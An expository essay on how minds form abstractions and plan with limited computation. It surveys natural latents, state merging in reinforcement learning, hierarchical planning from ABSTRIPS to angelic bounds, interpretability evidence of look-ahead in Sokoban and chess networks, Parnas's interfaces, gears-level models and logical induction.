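Two people can make the same predictions while thinking in completely different terms, so one person's concepts are not generally guaranteed to make sense in terms of the other's. Wentworth and Lorell prove when there is such a guarantee. Suppose Ruth and Omar divide a system into the same two parts and make the same predictions about them. Each has a latent that satisfies mediation, which means that it accounts for the whole connection between the parts. Ruth's latent is then guaranteed to be a function of Omar's, whichever mediating latent he has, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

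If Ruth's latent is natural, it can be determined from either part alone, so it belongs to what the parts have in common. Omar's latent accounts for everything the parts have in common, so it determines Ruth's. Conversely, suppose Ruth's latent is a function of any latent Omar could choose that satisfies mediation. He could choose the complete record of the first part, which satisfies mediation trivially, so Ruth's latent can be determined from the first part alone. He could also choose the complete record of the second part, so the same is true of that part, and Ruth's latent satisfies redundancy.

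The result also holds approximately, with errors that add up. If Omar thinks about the coin's exact bias and Ruth about which side came up more often in a batch of 1,000 flips, his concept determines hers to within about 0.12 bits, twice the 0.058. The guarantee doesn't hold in reverse, because Omar may know far more than Ruth. But when both latents are natural, each is a function of the other.

The assumptions are demanding for minds with limited computation. Real people disagree in their predictions and leave many connections unexplained. Even when one concept is a function of another, that function may be hard to compute. Wentworth pointed out on the AXRP podcast that a system could behave optimally while encrypting all its inputs and decrypting its outputs. The temperature of a gas would be somewhere inside such a system, but nobody without the key could find it. Wentworth's broader conjecture,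 the natural abstraction hypothesis, is that a wide range of minds will converge on roughly the same abstractions, and that these are mostly the ones humans use. The theorem makes this more plausible where natural latents exist, but it does not show that a mind will store them in a usable form.

The theory has changed a lot since 2025, mainly through work on a looser version of redundancy. This version requires one half of the flips to reveal nearly everything about the summary that both halves together reveal, though the summary itself may stay uncertain. The coin's exact bias meets this standard fairly well. It can't be determined precisely from 500 flips, but another 500 add only about half a bit of information about it. Wentworth and Lorell wanted to show that whenever a summary meets the looser standard, another summary meets the strict one with errors not much larger. They announced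 a proof in August 2025, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, but one step was invalid and they could not repair it.

A new, computer-checked proof from August 2026 shows that the strict summary's total error can always be kept to at most 1,771 times the looser one's. Later versions cut the factor to 96, and numerical searches suggest that the true figure is about 2. The factor is even smaller for the coin, where the exact bias has a total error of about 1 bit by the looser standard and the ten-point band has about 1.3 bits by the strict one. The translation theorem uses only the strict standard, so the failed proof did not affect it.

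A natural latent is a single summary, but zooming out usually involves several levels. *Condensation* presents Sam Eisenstat's theory of concepts, which has similar aims but allows many latents, each attached to its own set of observations. If a batch of coins came from two mints, each with its own typical defect, a model of the batch could have one variable for each mint and another for each coin. Eisenstat proves that, under certain conditions, two agents' variables will correspond level by level.

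### Merging states that are worth the same

None of this involves a goal, whereas reinforcement learning starts with one. An agent in state s picks an action a and receives a reward between 0 and 1 before moving to another state. Future rewards count for less because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ (gamma), a number below 1. The action value Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards.

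Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, a corrected version of a 2016 conference paper, study an agent that treats some states as identical. It may merge states s₁ and s₂ only if

$$|Q(s_1,a)-Q(s_2,a)|\le\varepsilon \quad\text{for every action } a$$

The agent then finds the best policy for the smaller, merged problem and follows it in the real one. From any starting state, the reward it loses compared with the true best policy is at most

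$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With a discount factor γ of 0.95, an agent can collect at most 1/(1 − γ), or 20 units. If merged states differ by at most ε = 0.001, the agent loses at most 0.8 units, or 4 per cent of that maximum. The limit on the loss rises to 8 units at ε = 0.01 and to 20 at ε = 0.025, where it equals the maximum and so guarantees nothing. Small differences can lead to large losses because errors add up in two ways. First, merging can distort each estimated action value by up to ε/(1 − γ), which is 0.02 units when ε is 0.001. The agent may overrate a bad action and underrate a good one, so a single choice can lose twice that, 0.04 units. Second, the agent may keep making such choices indefinitely, and the discounted total can reach 20 times the loss from one choice. The limit is lower for an agent that gives less weight to the future. With γ at 0.5, the maximum is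 2 units, and merging at ε = 0.01 loses at most 0.08 of them.

Leaving out details can make a planning problem much smaller. In one test problem, Upworld, the agent moves on a grid of ten rows and four columns and earns a reward only at the top. The column makes no difference, so the agent can merge each row into one state and plan over 10 states instead of 40 with no loss. A ten-row grid with a million columns would also shrink to 10 states.

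If the reward moved to the right-hand edge, the row would be irrelevant and the agent would have discarded the information it needed. Action values depend on the reward, so this kind of summary depends on the goal, as do the categories that Genewein and colleagues derived from a penalty on each bit of information. A natural latent doesn't depend on the goal. For example, the temperature of a gas is the same summary for a baker and a rocket engineer. But someone still has to choose the parts of the system, because neighbouring patches of gas share a passing sound wave that distant patches don't, and the temperature alone would not account for it.

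A goal-free summary is useful to a mind that faces unfamiliar problems, just as Beth's map was useful for unplanned errands, but it also keeps information that the present task does not need.

*Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) discusses another goal-free rule, which is to discard the details that nobody can predict and predict what is left. The ideal gas law, for example, relates pressure to temperature and ignores the position and velocity of every molecule. The AI researcher Yann LeCun is trying to build this rule into neural networks. A system that followed only this rule could summarise every input as the same constant, which is perfectly predictable, so LeCun also wants the summary to keep as much information about the input as possible. He expects systems to need several levels, with the higher ones dropping more detail and predicting further ahead. He calls deciding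 which level suits a given problem "a different story". That decision is a large part of zooming out, and neither natural latents nor merged states explain how a mind makes it.

Merging is also difficult because the agent must know the action values before it can compare them, and an agent that has the exact values has already solved the problem. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes this objection to exact merging, which often requires the full solution, "thereby defeating the purpose of abstraction". The hope is that a learner could estimate rough similarity with less computation. In their experiments, however, Abel and colleagues solved every problem first and merged afterwards, to see how much merging was possible.

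The paper also analyses a rule that can be applied without first solving the problem. It merges states whose immediate rewards and chances of leading to each merged state differ by at most ε. Its guarantee is much weaker. For a problem with 100 states and γ at 0.95, the guarantee rules nothing out once ε reaches about 0.000013, compared with 0.025 for the rule that uses action values. An agent that hasn't solved the problem therefore needs an ε almost 2,000 times smaller here to get any guarantee.

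### Where summaries fail

In another test problem, a taxi must pick up passengers and deliver them. Merging states with slightly different values did not reduce the taxi's reward at first, but the reward fell steeply once ε passed about 0.025. Abel and colleagues think that merging had by then erased some fact the taxi needed to finish the job, and a taxi that cannot finish receives no reward. A summary can therefore omit some details harmlessly until it omits one that the task requires.

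It is hard to tell from a summary alone when it will leave out something important. Wentworth said on AXRP that six numbers are enough to describe the position of a water bottle, although it contains an astronomical number of particles. Filan replied that one also needs to know whether the lid is open. The six numbers are enough for someone moving the bottle across a table, but someone about to put it in a bag with a laptop also needs to know about the lid, and couldn't tell from the six numbers that the bottle has one.

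Other summaries go wrong because of how a mind built them. In *Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency*, which its author labels highly speculative, Ruthenis suggests that people build new concepts from existing ones, either by combining parts (a social group is a group of humans) or by analogy (atoms are like billiard balls). Ideally, chunking then hides how the mind built the new concept. If chunking works badly, the abstraction is "leaky" and carries traces of what it was made from. A student who pictures atoms as billiard balls will expect them to bounce off one another and have to unlearn that before chemical bonds make sense.

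Ruthenis worries most about leaks in goals. Suppose a program has learned to pursue the gold coin in a video game and then has to act in the real world, where there are no such coins. It would have to redefine its goal in terms of objects that exist there. If the new definition is leaky, the program may pursue a goal rather different from its original one, or different goals in different settings.

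Some systems have no good summary. Wentworth and Lorell note that natural latents do not always exist. For example, if two witnesses to a coin toss each misreport it one time in ten, their reports share about 0.32 bits of information. The true result explains the whole connection between the reports, but someone who hears only one witness still lacks 0.47 bits about the result, more than the two reports share. Abel and colleagues include a similar case, a problem with 100 states in which every action leads at random to one of two arbitrary states. No two states had identical action values, so exact merging left all 100 in place. Looser merging shrank the problem, but the agent's reward fell steadily as the problem got smaller.

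### Bennett's objection

Every summary is built on a set of basic distinctions, such as heads and tails or the squares of a grid. Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, argues that this set limits any software mind. A program does nothing until a machine interprets it, and its behavior depends on the interpreter. He thinks calling the program itself intelligent repeats Descartes's mistake of separating the mind from the body. As an example, he points to AIXI, which can be said to achieve the highest possible score only if AIXI and the test use the same reference machine.

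Bennett prefers to describe a system by its "abstraction layer", the finite vocabulary of facts in which it can represent a task. He holds that the best way to learn from few examples is to choose the least restrictive rule that fits them, since an unnecessarily specific rule is less likely to work on new cases. But a system can choose only among the rules its vocabulary can express. A sorting machine with a black-and-white camera cannot express the rule "keep the red tomatoes". It may have to use a list of shades and shapes that fits the tomatoes it has seen but fails on others. Bennett therefore calls the layer "a bottleneck on intelligence", and he expects artificial general intelligence to be "safer, but more limited" than theorists have supposed.

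The bottleneck affects brains as well as software, because both are finite. Bennett grants that nobody can build a system with an infinite vocabulary, and that too large a vocabulary can make tasks intractable. A theory of how minds cope with limited computation already assumes that they work with a limited set of distinctions.

A mind can also build new concepts from a fixed vocabulary. *Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency* gives the example of the NAND gate, an electronic component that outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1. Engineers can build any logical circuit out of NAND gates alone. Some patterns would take millions of them, which is why Ruthenis thinks a mind also needs chunking. A mind with that ability needs more time and memory if its vocabulary is poor, but the poor vocabulary rules out much less than it seems to.

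The sorting machine still cannot recover a colour that its camera never recorded, however cleverly it combines the data it has. It would need a new camera. Similarly, people could not observe infrared light until they built instruments that detect it. Whether a software mind could do the same depends on what equipment it can obtain.

Bennett is right that rating a program means little without specifying the machine that runs it, which Russell and Subramanian's definition already does. His conclusion about safety is much less well supported. He derives an upper bound on intelligence from the best possible choice of vocabulary and rule, but a machine could fall far short of that bound and still be much more capable than any human.

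## Planning before every step is understood

The office manager in Leeds booked a lorry in Mombasa before she knew what the customs officers would ask for. She left the customs step blank in her plan, so she didn't have to work through every combination of ways to pack, load, ship and clear a crate.

The saving is easy to calculate. Suppose a task takes 12 steps, with 10 options at each. A blind search may have to try 10<sup>12</sup> sequences. Now suppose the planner knows three intermediate goals that divide the task into four stretches of three steps. Each stretch has 1,000 possible sequences, and the planner can search one stretch at a time, so the total is only 4,000. In general, dividing a task into k equal stretches changes the number of sequences as follows:

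$$b^{d}\;\longrightarrow\;k\,b^{d/k}$$

Here b is the number of options at each step and d is the number of steps. Each step within a stretch multiplies the number of sequences to search by b, but the total search is only the sum of the searches for each stretch.

The computer scientist Richard Korf published a standard analysis of this saving in 1987, but Minsky (1961) had already made the argument in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*. He calculated that in a 20-step search with 10 branches at each step, four intermediate goals would cut the number of trials from 10<sup>20</sup> to 50,000. He added that a planner does not need to be good at finding such goals. Even if it fails a million times before it finds a good set, it still needs about two billion times fewer trials than a blind search.

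The calculation assumes that the intermediate goals are right. If one of them is not part of any working plan, the planner can search all four stretches without finding a plan. The calculation also assumes that work on one stretch does not undo work on another. Korf (1985) gives the 2 × 2 × 2 Rubik's Cube as a counterexample. The natural intermediate goals are to place the pieces one after another, but every method Korf knew of has to disturb pieces already in place. His remedy was a program that learns "macro-operators", fixed sequences of moves that disturb the solved pieces and then put them back.

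### Ignoring the minor conditions first

A planner also needs a way to find intermediate goals. ABSTRIPS, a program Earl Sacerdoti described in 1974, found them by ignoring details at first. Every action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before the action is possible. ABSTRIPS gave each precondition a number for how critical it was. It first planned using only the most critical preconditions, then considered the others level by level, adding actions to satisfy them.

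Suppose a robot has to move a box to another room. The box's position is critical, but whether the door is open is minor, because the robot can open it on arrival. The outline is to go to the box and push it into the other room. At the next level of detail, the planner takes the closed door into account and adds a step to open it. It uses the intended result of each outline step as an intermediate goal for this more detailed search.

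Knoblock (1994), in *Automatically Generating Abstractions for Planning*, points out that doors are not always minor details. If the task is to leave a certain door closed, the robot may have to plan a route just to reach it. Knoblock's program ALPINE therefore works out a new ranking for every problem, which took between 0.3 and 4.5 seconds on the computers of the time. It accepts a ranking only if filling in the details can never undo what the outline has achieved. With these rankings, the planner searched much less and found shorter solutions than it did without abstraction. It may still have to abandon one outline and start on another, because the rule doesn't guarantee that an outline can work.

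Even a ranking that obeys the rule can make planning exponentially less efficient. Bäckström and Jonsson (1995), in *Planning with Abstraction Hierarchies can be Exponentially Less Efficient*, constructed a problem that amounts to a row of paired light switches. All the switches start off, and the goal is to turn on the last pair. In each pair, switch A can be flipped only while both switches of the previous pair are off, and switch B only while both are on. The switches in the first pair can be flipped at any time.

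A planner that settles A before B can turn on the last A immediately. It then turns on the previous pair by the same method, and finally the last B. With ten pairs, this takes 20 moves. A planner that settles B before A has to turn the previous pair on and then off again. Each of those changes requires turning the pair before it on and off, so the number of changes doubles with every pair, and the plan takes 2,046 moves.

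ALPINE accepts both rankings and picks between them arbitrarily. A planner that used a standard heuristic and no abstraction would solve the problem quickly. This example shows that Minsky was too optimistic when he wrote that practically any ability to plan helps on a hard problem. Bäckström and Jonsson also proved that choosing the best of ALPINE's permitted rankings is NP-hard. A fast method that always found the best ranking could therefore also be used to solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast solution.

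Some newer systems learn their intermediate goals from examples. *What Matters in Hierarchical Search for Combinatorial Reasoning Problems?* (2024) covers several, including kSubS. One part of kSubS proposes goals that should be a fixed number of steps closer to the solution, another looks for a path to each, and a third estimates which is most worth pursuing. The system builds its plan only from goals it can reach, so it discards many bad proposals after a short search. A successor, AdaSubS, proposes goals at several distances.

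### Proving that an outline will work

ABSTRIPS could test whether an outline worked only by trying to fill it in. Bhaskara Marthi, Stuart Russell and Jason Wolfe developed a way to determine this sooner in some cases. Wolfe's *Hierarchical Methods for Optimal Long-Term Planning* gives the example of earning a PhD. A student who plans the degree in large actions, such as delivering a conference talk, would like to know whether the plan works before thinking about individual keystrokes.

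In this approach, an unfilled step stands for all the detailed ways of carrying it out, and the planner has a lower and an upper bound on its cost. No way of doing the step costs less than the lower bound. At least one way is sure to cost no more than the upper bound, wherever the step starts within some permitted set of situations, and the planner doesn't need to know which way that is. Marthi, Russell and Wolfe call the approach "angelic" because the planner will choose how to carry out the step, so one good way is enough, whereas every way would have to be good if an opponent were choosing.

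The office manager could have used bounds like these, in days:

| Step | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Crating and the lorry to the port | 2 | 4 |
| Ship to Mombasa | 25 | 32 |
| Customs | 3 | 14 |
| Lorry to Nairobi and installation | 2 | 5 |
| Whole outline | 32 | 55 |

If the microscope must reach Nairobi within 60 days, she can commit to the outline and book the second lorry before working out the customs step, because the upper bound guarantees that some way of filling in the steps takes at most 55 days. If the deadline is 30 days, the lower bound rules out every way of filling in the steps, so she can drop the ship and ask about air freight without reading the customs forms.

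With a deadline of 45 days, she can't tell from the bounds whether the outline will finish on time, so she has to find out more. Customs is a good place to start, because its bounds are furthest apart. If a clearing agent guarantees to clear the crate within four days, the upper bound for the whole outline falls to 45 days and she can commit to it.

In *Admissible Abstractions for Near-optimal Task and Motion Planning*, Vega-Brown and Roy (2018) work out when a planner can add bounds in this way. Upper bounds can be added only if every situation in which one step might end is a permitted starting point for the next. If the ship might unload at a different port, the five-day limit on the last step no longer applies. Lower bounds can be added if at least some of the situations in which one step might end are permitted starting points for the next. If none are, the lower bound is infinite and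 no plan of that form exists.

Vega-Brown and Roy also give two conditions under which a planner never discards the best plan. The bounds must be true, and when the planner replaces a step with more detailed versions, those versions together must cover every way of doing the step. The planner can then safely discard any outline whose lower bound is above another's upper bound. They tested the method on problems such as one in which a robot has to press switches to open the doors in its way, and found near-optimal plans in problems with 10<sup>13</sup> states.

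Once the planner has proved an outline sound, it can work backwards from the goal to choose a specific situation for each step to end in, then solve each step as a separate problem. This achieves the reduction in search that Minsky and Korf calculated, because the proof guarantees that the intermediate goals are right and that each step can begin where the previous one ends.

But the planner needs a source for its bounds. Finding the exact cost of a step can be as hard as solving the original problem, so Vega-Brown and Roy use facts that are easier to find, such as distances. If the planner knows nothing about a step, it can only bound the cost between zero and infinity, which proves nothing. The office manager guessed that customs would take two weeks, so she had no guarantee that her outline would work. Much everyday planning relies on such guesses, and the theory applies to it only to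 the extent that people can reliably bound what they don't know.

### Relaxing a problem and searching again

Ignoring some of a problem's constraints can give a lower bound without any special knowledge of the step. *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (Wentworth, 2022) builds on the same idea. It opens with a colleague whose job included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, resolving neighbours' complaints and shipping books abroad by Christmas. He did most of these things only once, so he can't have had a separate method for each. Wentworth's explanation is that he used general-purpose search, a process that takes a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that achieves it.

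Wentworth thinks people plan by working through constraints one at a time, rather than by "babble and prune", a common picture of search in which a planner generates complete plans and throws out the bad ones. Someone planning a shopping trip with a full diary and a dozen shops to choose from looks for a free hour first, because free hours are scarce, and then picks a shop near wherever she will be. When she remembers that frozen food has to go straight home, she moves the trip to the end of the day.

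She relaxed the problem by ignoring most of its constraints. She solved the easier version, used the solution to narrow down the real problem, and brought the other constraints back in. The same procedure works in a maze. Without the walls, the shortest route to the exit is a straight line. The search algorithm A* uses the length of that line as a guide. For each partial route, it adds the distance covered so far to the straight-line distance still to go, and it extends the route with the lowest total. Walls can only make a route longer, so the straight-line distance is a lower bound on the length of the real route. It doesn't provide an upper bound, because a maze may have no way out.

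The process can also call itself. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, it can search for a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento and another from Sacramento to Seattle. A program with Seattle fixed as its destination could not search for a route to Sacramento. A search that calls itself on subproblems must therefore accept its goal as an input. This makes it retargetable, since anyone who can change the input can give it a different goal.

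Minsky described almost the same loop in 1961. His planner forms a plan, tries the first step and changes the plan if the step fails. If a step is too difficult, the planner applies the entire procedure to that step. Wentworth pays more attention to what happens when the goal changes. He argues that heuristics depend mostly on the environment, so a search can reuse many of them for a new goal. Retargeting the search would be of little use if every goal needed new heuristics. For example, finding a free hour first is a good rule for a busy person planning a meeting, a workout, a shopping trip or a visit to the cinema. Similarly, straight-line distance is a decent guide for road trips between most pairs of towns.

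The procedure doesn't specify which constraints to ignore. Leon Lang, commenting on the essay, suspected that a planner needs a good set of abstractions before "relax the problem" is a clear instruction. Bäckström and Jonsson's switch example supports his suspicion, because the planner uses 20 moves or 2,046 depending on the order in which it considers details. Lang also asked whether solving the smaller problems still takes trial and error. Wentworth replied that trial and error is fine once a problem is small, and that most of the work is making it small.

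Other commenters disputed the name. Oliver Sourbut thought the definition was too broad because it seems to include the standard least-squares formula for fitting a line to data. That formula takes any such problem and calculates the best answer directly, without considering alternatives. Sourbut would call a process "search" only if it proposes and weighs options. TurnTrout suggested "general-purpose planning" instead, because "search" brings to mind particular algorithms such as A*. Wentworth replied that he wanted people to think of those algorithms, because they don't work by babble and prune either.

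Wentworth's definition covers only a system's inputs and outputs, which is enough for someone who wants to know whether the system would accept a different goal. Sourbut's narrower sense fits the four-part definition of general intelligence better, because the least-squares formula provides no way to leave a gap in a plan or drop an outline that isn't working.

### Whether trained networks search

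Programmers wrote A*'s search procedure, but a neural network's procedure comes from training. One can't tell from good moves alone whether the network searches or has learned a large collection of heuristics. Wentworth expects training on varied problems to favour search. Ivan Vendrov, who had earlier argued that it would not, found the case for relaxation persuasive. But he thought a search that calls itself would have an advantage only in recurrent networks, which run the same weights repeatedly, and not in transformers, the design behind most language models.

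Some networks do rely on heuristics. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves from the board game Othello, and found that it kept track of the board internally. A 2024 analysis, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, attributed much of this tracking to many separate rules, each applying to a particular pattern of moves and occupied squares. However, Othello-GPT is a weak test of whether networks learn to search, because it only had to produce legal moves, which doesn't require looking ahead.

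Planning matters more in Sokoban because the player can push boxes onto marked squares but never pull them, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The network in these studies is recurrent and learned from rewards alone, without a built-in search procedure. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) recounts an experiment in which the network received the opening position ten times before it had to move. The extra time raised its solve rate by 4.7 per cent, but would have done little for a collection of fixed responses.

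Researchers have also found the plans inside such networks. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a particular fact from a network's internal activity. The probes could predict, square by square, where the agent and the boxes would later go. The network seemed to refine this plan as it ran, and when the researchers altered the plan, the agent's behaviour changed. They suggested that the network searches both forwards from the present position and backwards from the goal.

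*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* examines the mechanism in more detail. It shows that many of the network's channels, which are grids of numbers laid over the board, directly represent a tendency to move in a certain direction, either soon or later. It also examines how the network's weights extend these paths over time. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that the planning carries over to levels larger than the original design could accept. The agent also paces about in some levels, which gives it more time to compute and helps explain why extra thinking time improves its play.

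This is good evidence of search in Sourbut's sense, but only weak evidence of general-purpose search. The network can handle levels with the marked squares in new places, so it is retargetable within Sokoban. But the researchers changed its plans, not its objective, and did not show that it could plan just as well for a different objective, such as keeping every box off the marked squares.

The chess evidence comes from a transformer, the kind of network that Vendrov thought less likely to search. Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine, plays by combining a network with a separate search program, but the network can also choose moves alone. Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied the network by itself, using puzzles that are hard to solve without considering future moves. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) summarises the three kinds of evidence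 that Jenner and colleagues found.

For one test, Jenner and colleagues altered a position slightly, for example by removing a piece, so that the network's answer changed a lot but a weaker network's answer hardly did. They copied the network's internal activity for one square from the altered position into its run on the original. If the network's confidence in the right move fell, it had been using information stored at that square. The square where the player's next move but one would land had an unusually large effect, although nothing had moved there yet. (Chess programmers call this the third move, counting the opponent's reply as the second.)

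Jenner and colleagues also found parts of the network that carry information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. Blocking only this flow of information greatly lowered the probability the network gave to the right move. A probe could also predict the third move from the network's internal activity. Together, these results show that the network computes at least one continuation of the game before it moves, but not that it compares many, as a conventional chess program does.

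To see what happens to the solutions this look-ahead finds, Sandmann and colleagues then worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. In one puzzle, its choice changed from queen moves to greedy captures, then to checks, then to a quiet rook move, and became the winning knight sacrifice only at the end. The earlier stages resembled familiar chess heuristics of increasing sophistication.

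In many other puzzles, the network found the right move partway through its computation but then chose another. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved under the same selection rules. Almost half of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate. The network could follow the winning lines, since it gave each later move a probability of more than half once the earlier ones had been played. Its separate estimate of who is winning also favoured the right move over the chosen one in 97 per cent of cases.

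The network still looked ahead on the forgotten puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated all three earlier tests on them, the future moves were still present and still affected the output, though the effects were somewhat smaller. The network discarded the right move later in its processing, and in 63 per cent of the puzzles that move ranked first until the last stage. The right move involved a sacrifice in 87 per cent of the puzzles, and in 68 per cent the network replaced the solution with a quiet move. Its late layers increasingly favour safe positions over aggressive ones, which is usually sensible in chess but wrong in these puzzles.

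Overall, the late layers improve the network's play far more than they harm it. Its moves have an Elo chess rating of about 1,080 after eleven layers and 2,268 after the last. But the preference for safety causes many of the mistakes. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network away from that preference, it played the right move in 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles.

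## Reasoning about a black box

A chess player who meets Leela's network online sees only its moves, and may not even know that the opponent is a network. Sandmann and colleagues had all of its weights, but the multiplications behind a single move are too many for anyone to do by hand. The programmer of a chess website could study the network's design but doesn't need to, because the site only sends the network a position and receives a move.

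All three treat the network as a black box, for different reasons. The player does not know what is inside it, so he or she has to generalise from past games. The researchers know what is inside but cannot follow every step, so they have to estimate the results of calculations they haven't done. The programmer chooses to ignore the inside, and can rely on a specification if there is a good one.

### What an interface promises

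Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, compared two ways of dividing a small program that makes an index. For each line of text, the program lists every version made by repeatedly moving the first word to the end. It then sorts the versions of all the lines alphabetically. For example, "Ships carry crates" also appears as "carry crates ships" and "crates ships carry", so a reader can find the line under any of its words.

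The conventional approach was to make each step (reading, shifting, alphabetising and printing) a module, a part that one programmer could write separately. But every module then depended on how the lines were stored in memory, so all of them would have to change if the program stopped packing four characters into each unit of memory.

Parnas preferred what he called "information hiding". Each module contains a design decision that no other module depends on, and the others use it only through an interface, a short list of functions with stated results. For example, CHAR(3,2,1) returns the first character of the second word on line 3. A programmer can count on that result even after a colleague has rewritten how the program stores lines.

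The programmer can't count on anything that the specification leaves out. Another function, ITH(i), returns the version that comes ith in alphabetical order, provided that the program has already called a setup function. The specification does not fix when the sorting happens, so the module might sort the whole list during setup or search for each entry on request. Parnas designed it so that users could not detect the difference, though they might by timing the calls, since only the waiting times differ. A user with a deadline would need a specification that also covers time.

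A specification can also contain too much information. Parnas specified the order in which the shifting module lists its versions, although the rest of the program did not need it to be specified. He later called this a design error, because it ruled out a module that produced the versions in alphabetical order and so made the alphabetiser unnecessary.

Ignoring the inside of a module saves programmers work but may make more for the computer. Parnas warned that unless programmers had special tools for joining modules together, his version of the program could run much more slowly, because it would keep switching between them.

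A contract of this kind also helps with an unfilled step in a plan. The clearing agent's guarantee of four days, for example, let the office manager commit to her outline. But she needed a reason to believe the agent, and since she couldn't look inside and check, as a programmer can with a module, she could only ask how the agent had done in the past.

### When tests are enough

Suppose a box passes 300 tests on inputs drawn at random from those it will receive later. A box that fails on 1 input in 100 or more would have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing them all, so users can be fairly confident that this one fails less often than that. They can conclude this without knowing anything about the inside of the box, as long as the later inputs come from the same source as the tests and the box stays the same.

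John Wentworth's essay *Gears vs Behavior* is about what happens when those conditions fail. His example is a gearbox with a crank on one side and a wheel on the other. Hundreds of teams study recordings of the crank and wheel and together produce a statistical model that predicts the wheel's motion almost perfectly. Then somebody attaches a motor that turns the crank faster than any human could, or flips a previously untouched switch that disconnects the gears. The recordings contain nothing like either case, but a person who has looked inside can see what the switch does.

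Wentworth calls a model "gears-level" if it makes predictions about a system's internals that could be false even if all its predictions about the system's behaviour are correct. A box with three gears and a box with five can turn a wheel identically, so turning the crank cannot distinguish them. A gears-level model must specify whether the box has three gears or five.

His main real-world example is the Phillips curve. Almost a century of economic data showed that unemployment was low when inflation was high. In the 1970s, central banks pursued more inflation to keep unemployment down, a policy nobody had tried while the data were accumulating, and both inflation and unemployment stayed high for several years. The economists Edmund Phelps and Milton Friedman had predicted that the pattern would break down, because they had modelled how people would behave once they expected prices to rise.

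Someone who knows only the number and sizes of the gears in a gearbox won't predict that a fast enough motor will strip their teeth. Wentworth therefore goes too far when he says that the motor is no problem for someone who knows what the gears look like. Each gear is still a black box to that person. Opening the gearbox replaces one black box with several smaller ones, which helps because people have used gears in thousands of other machines and know a good deal about how they behave, even if this combination of them is new.

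Wentworth accepts that models without gears can predict very well if data are plentiful and conditions don't change. He also shows that a box's behaviour can reveal something about what is inside it. If the wheel's motion depends only on what the crank is doing now, the box probably contains no flywheel.

In the nineteenth century, the astronomer Rudolf Wolf rolled a pair of dice 20,000 times. In 1979, E. T. Jaynes inferred from Wolf's records that one die was slightly shorter along the axis from the 3 to the 4. Anyone who found the die could check this with calipers. But Jaynes also relied on knowing how people make dice, which he could not have learned from the rolls.

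### Uncertainty about a known calculation

Seeing inside a box is not always enough to predict its output. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a computer that works out whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is odd or even. Someone who has read the program knows everything relevant about the machine but still doesn't know the answer. This uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has is called logical uncertainty. More thinking can remove it, unlike uncertainty about how an unseen coin landed.

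An ordinary computer can find that digit quickly, but not the one in position 10<sup>1,000,000</sup>. Unless there is some shortcut, a sensible reasoner should give each possible value of the latter digit about a 1 in 10 chance.

Standard probability theory does not allow this, because it describes a reasoner who has already done every possible calculation. If A implies B, the theory requires B to be at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is in fact a 7. In formal logic, any statement implies every true statement, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7, and anyone certain of the sum must be equally certain of the digit.

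Garrabrant and colleagues wanted a standard for reasoners who have not worked out all the consequences of what they know. They imagined a market in mathematical statements, where a share pays $1 if its statement is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 10 cents then represents a probability of 10 per cent. Prices can change every day, while a slow process, such as mathematicians checking proofs, adds to a list of theorems. The traders are computer programs that place orders based on the prices so far. An efficient trader can run for longer each day, but its running time on day n can grow no faster than some fixed power of n.

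If the market kept selling "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents after the proof had appeared, a trader could buy a share every day and gain 50 cents each time. In general, a trader exploits the market if the set of values

$$\{\,W(T_1+T_2+\dots+T_n)\;:\;n\ge 1,\ W \text{ consistent with } D_n\,\}$$

has a lower limit but no upper limit. T₁ to Tₙ are the trader's orders up to day n, including the cash it paid or received, and Dₙ is the list of theorems on that day. W is any way of labelling all statements true or false that does not openly contradict the list, and W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) is what the trader's holdings would be worth if those labels were right. An exploiting trader therefore risks only a fixed sum, while its possible gains have no ceiling. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader can exploit the market.

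This criterion is enough to produce the 1 chance in 10. Suppose the market offers shares in a new claim every day, each stating that some very distant digit of pi is a 7, and always prices them at 20 cents. A trader that sells them pays out $1 about one time in ten, so it gains an average of 10 cents a share. If it keeps its bets small relative to its funds, it will never go broke, and its winnings will grow without limit. Prices that satisfy the criterion must therefore approach 10 cents. If there were a quick way to predict the digits, a trader could use it, and the prices would have to reflect it. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the theory, applies the same argument to every pattern that an efficient program can detect.

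Garrabrant and colleagues prove many other consequences. The price of each statement converges, because otherwise a trader could keep buying low and selling high. In the limit, the prices obey the ordinary laws of probability, with every theorem at $1. Prices can also become accurate before a proof is available. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof of this, and each run takes far longer than the one before. As n grows, the price on day n of "run n will output 0, 1 or 2" still approaches $1, even if the run will not finish for centuries.

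They compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who received a stream of remarkable formulas from Srinivasa Ramanujan, often without proofs. In their telling, once Hardy had verified enough of the formulas, he treated Ramanujan as a black box with a good record and began to trust new formulas before he could check them.

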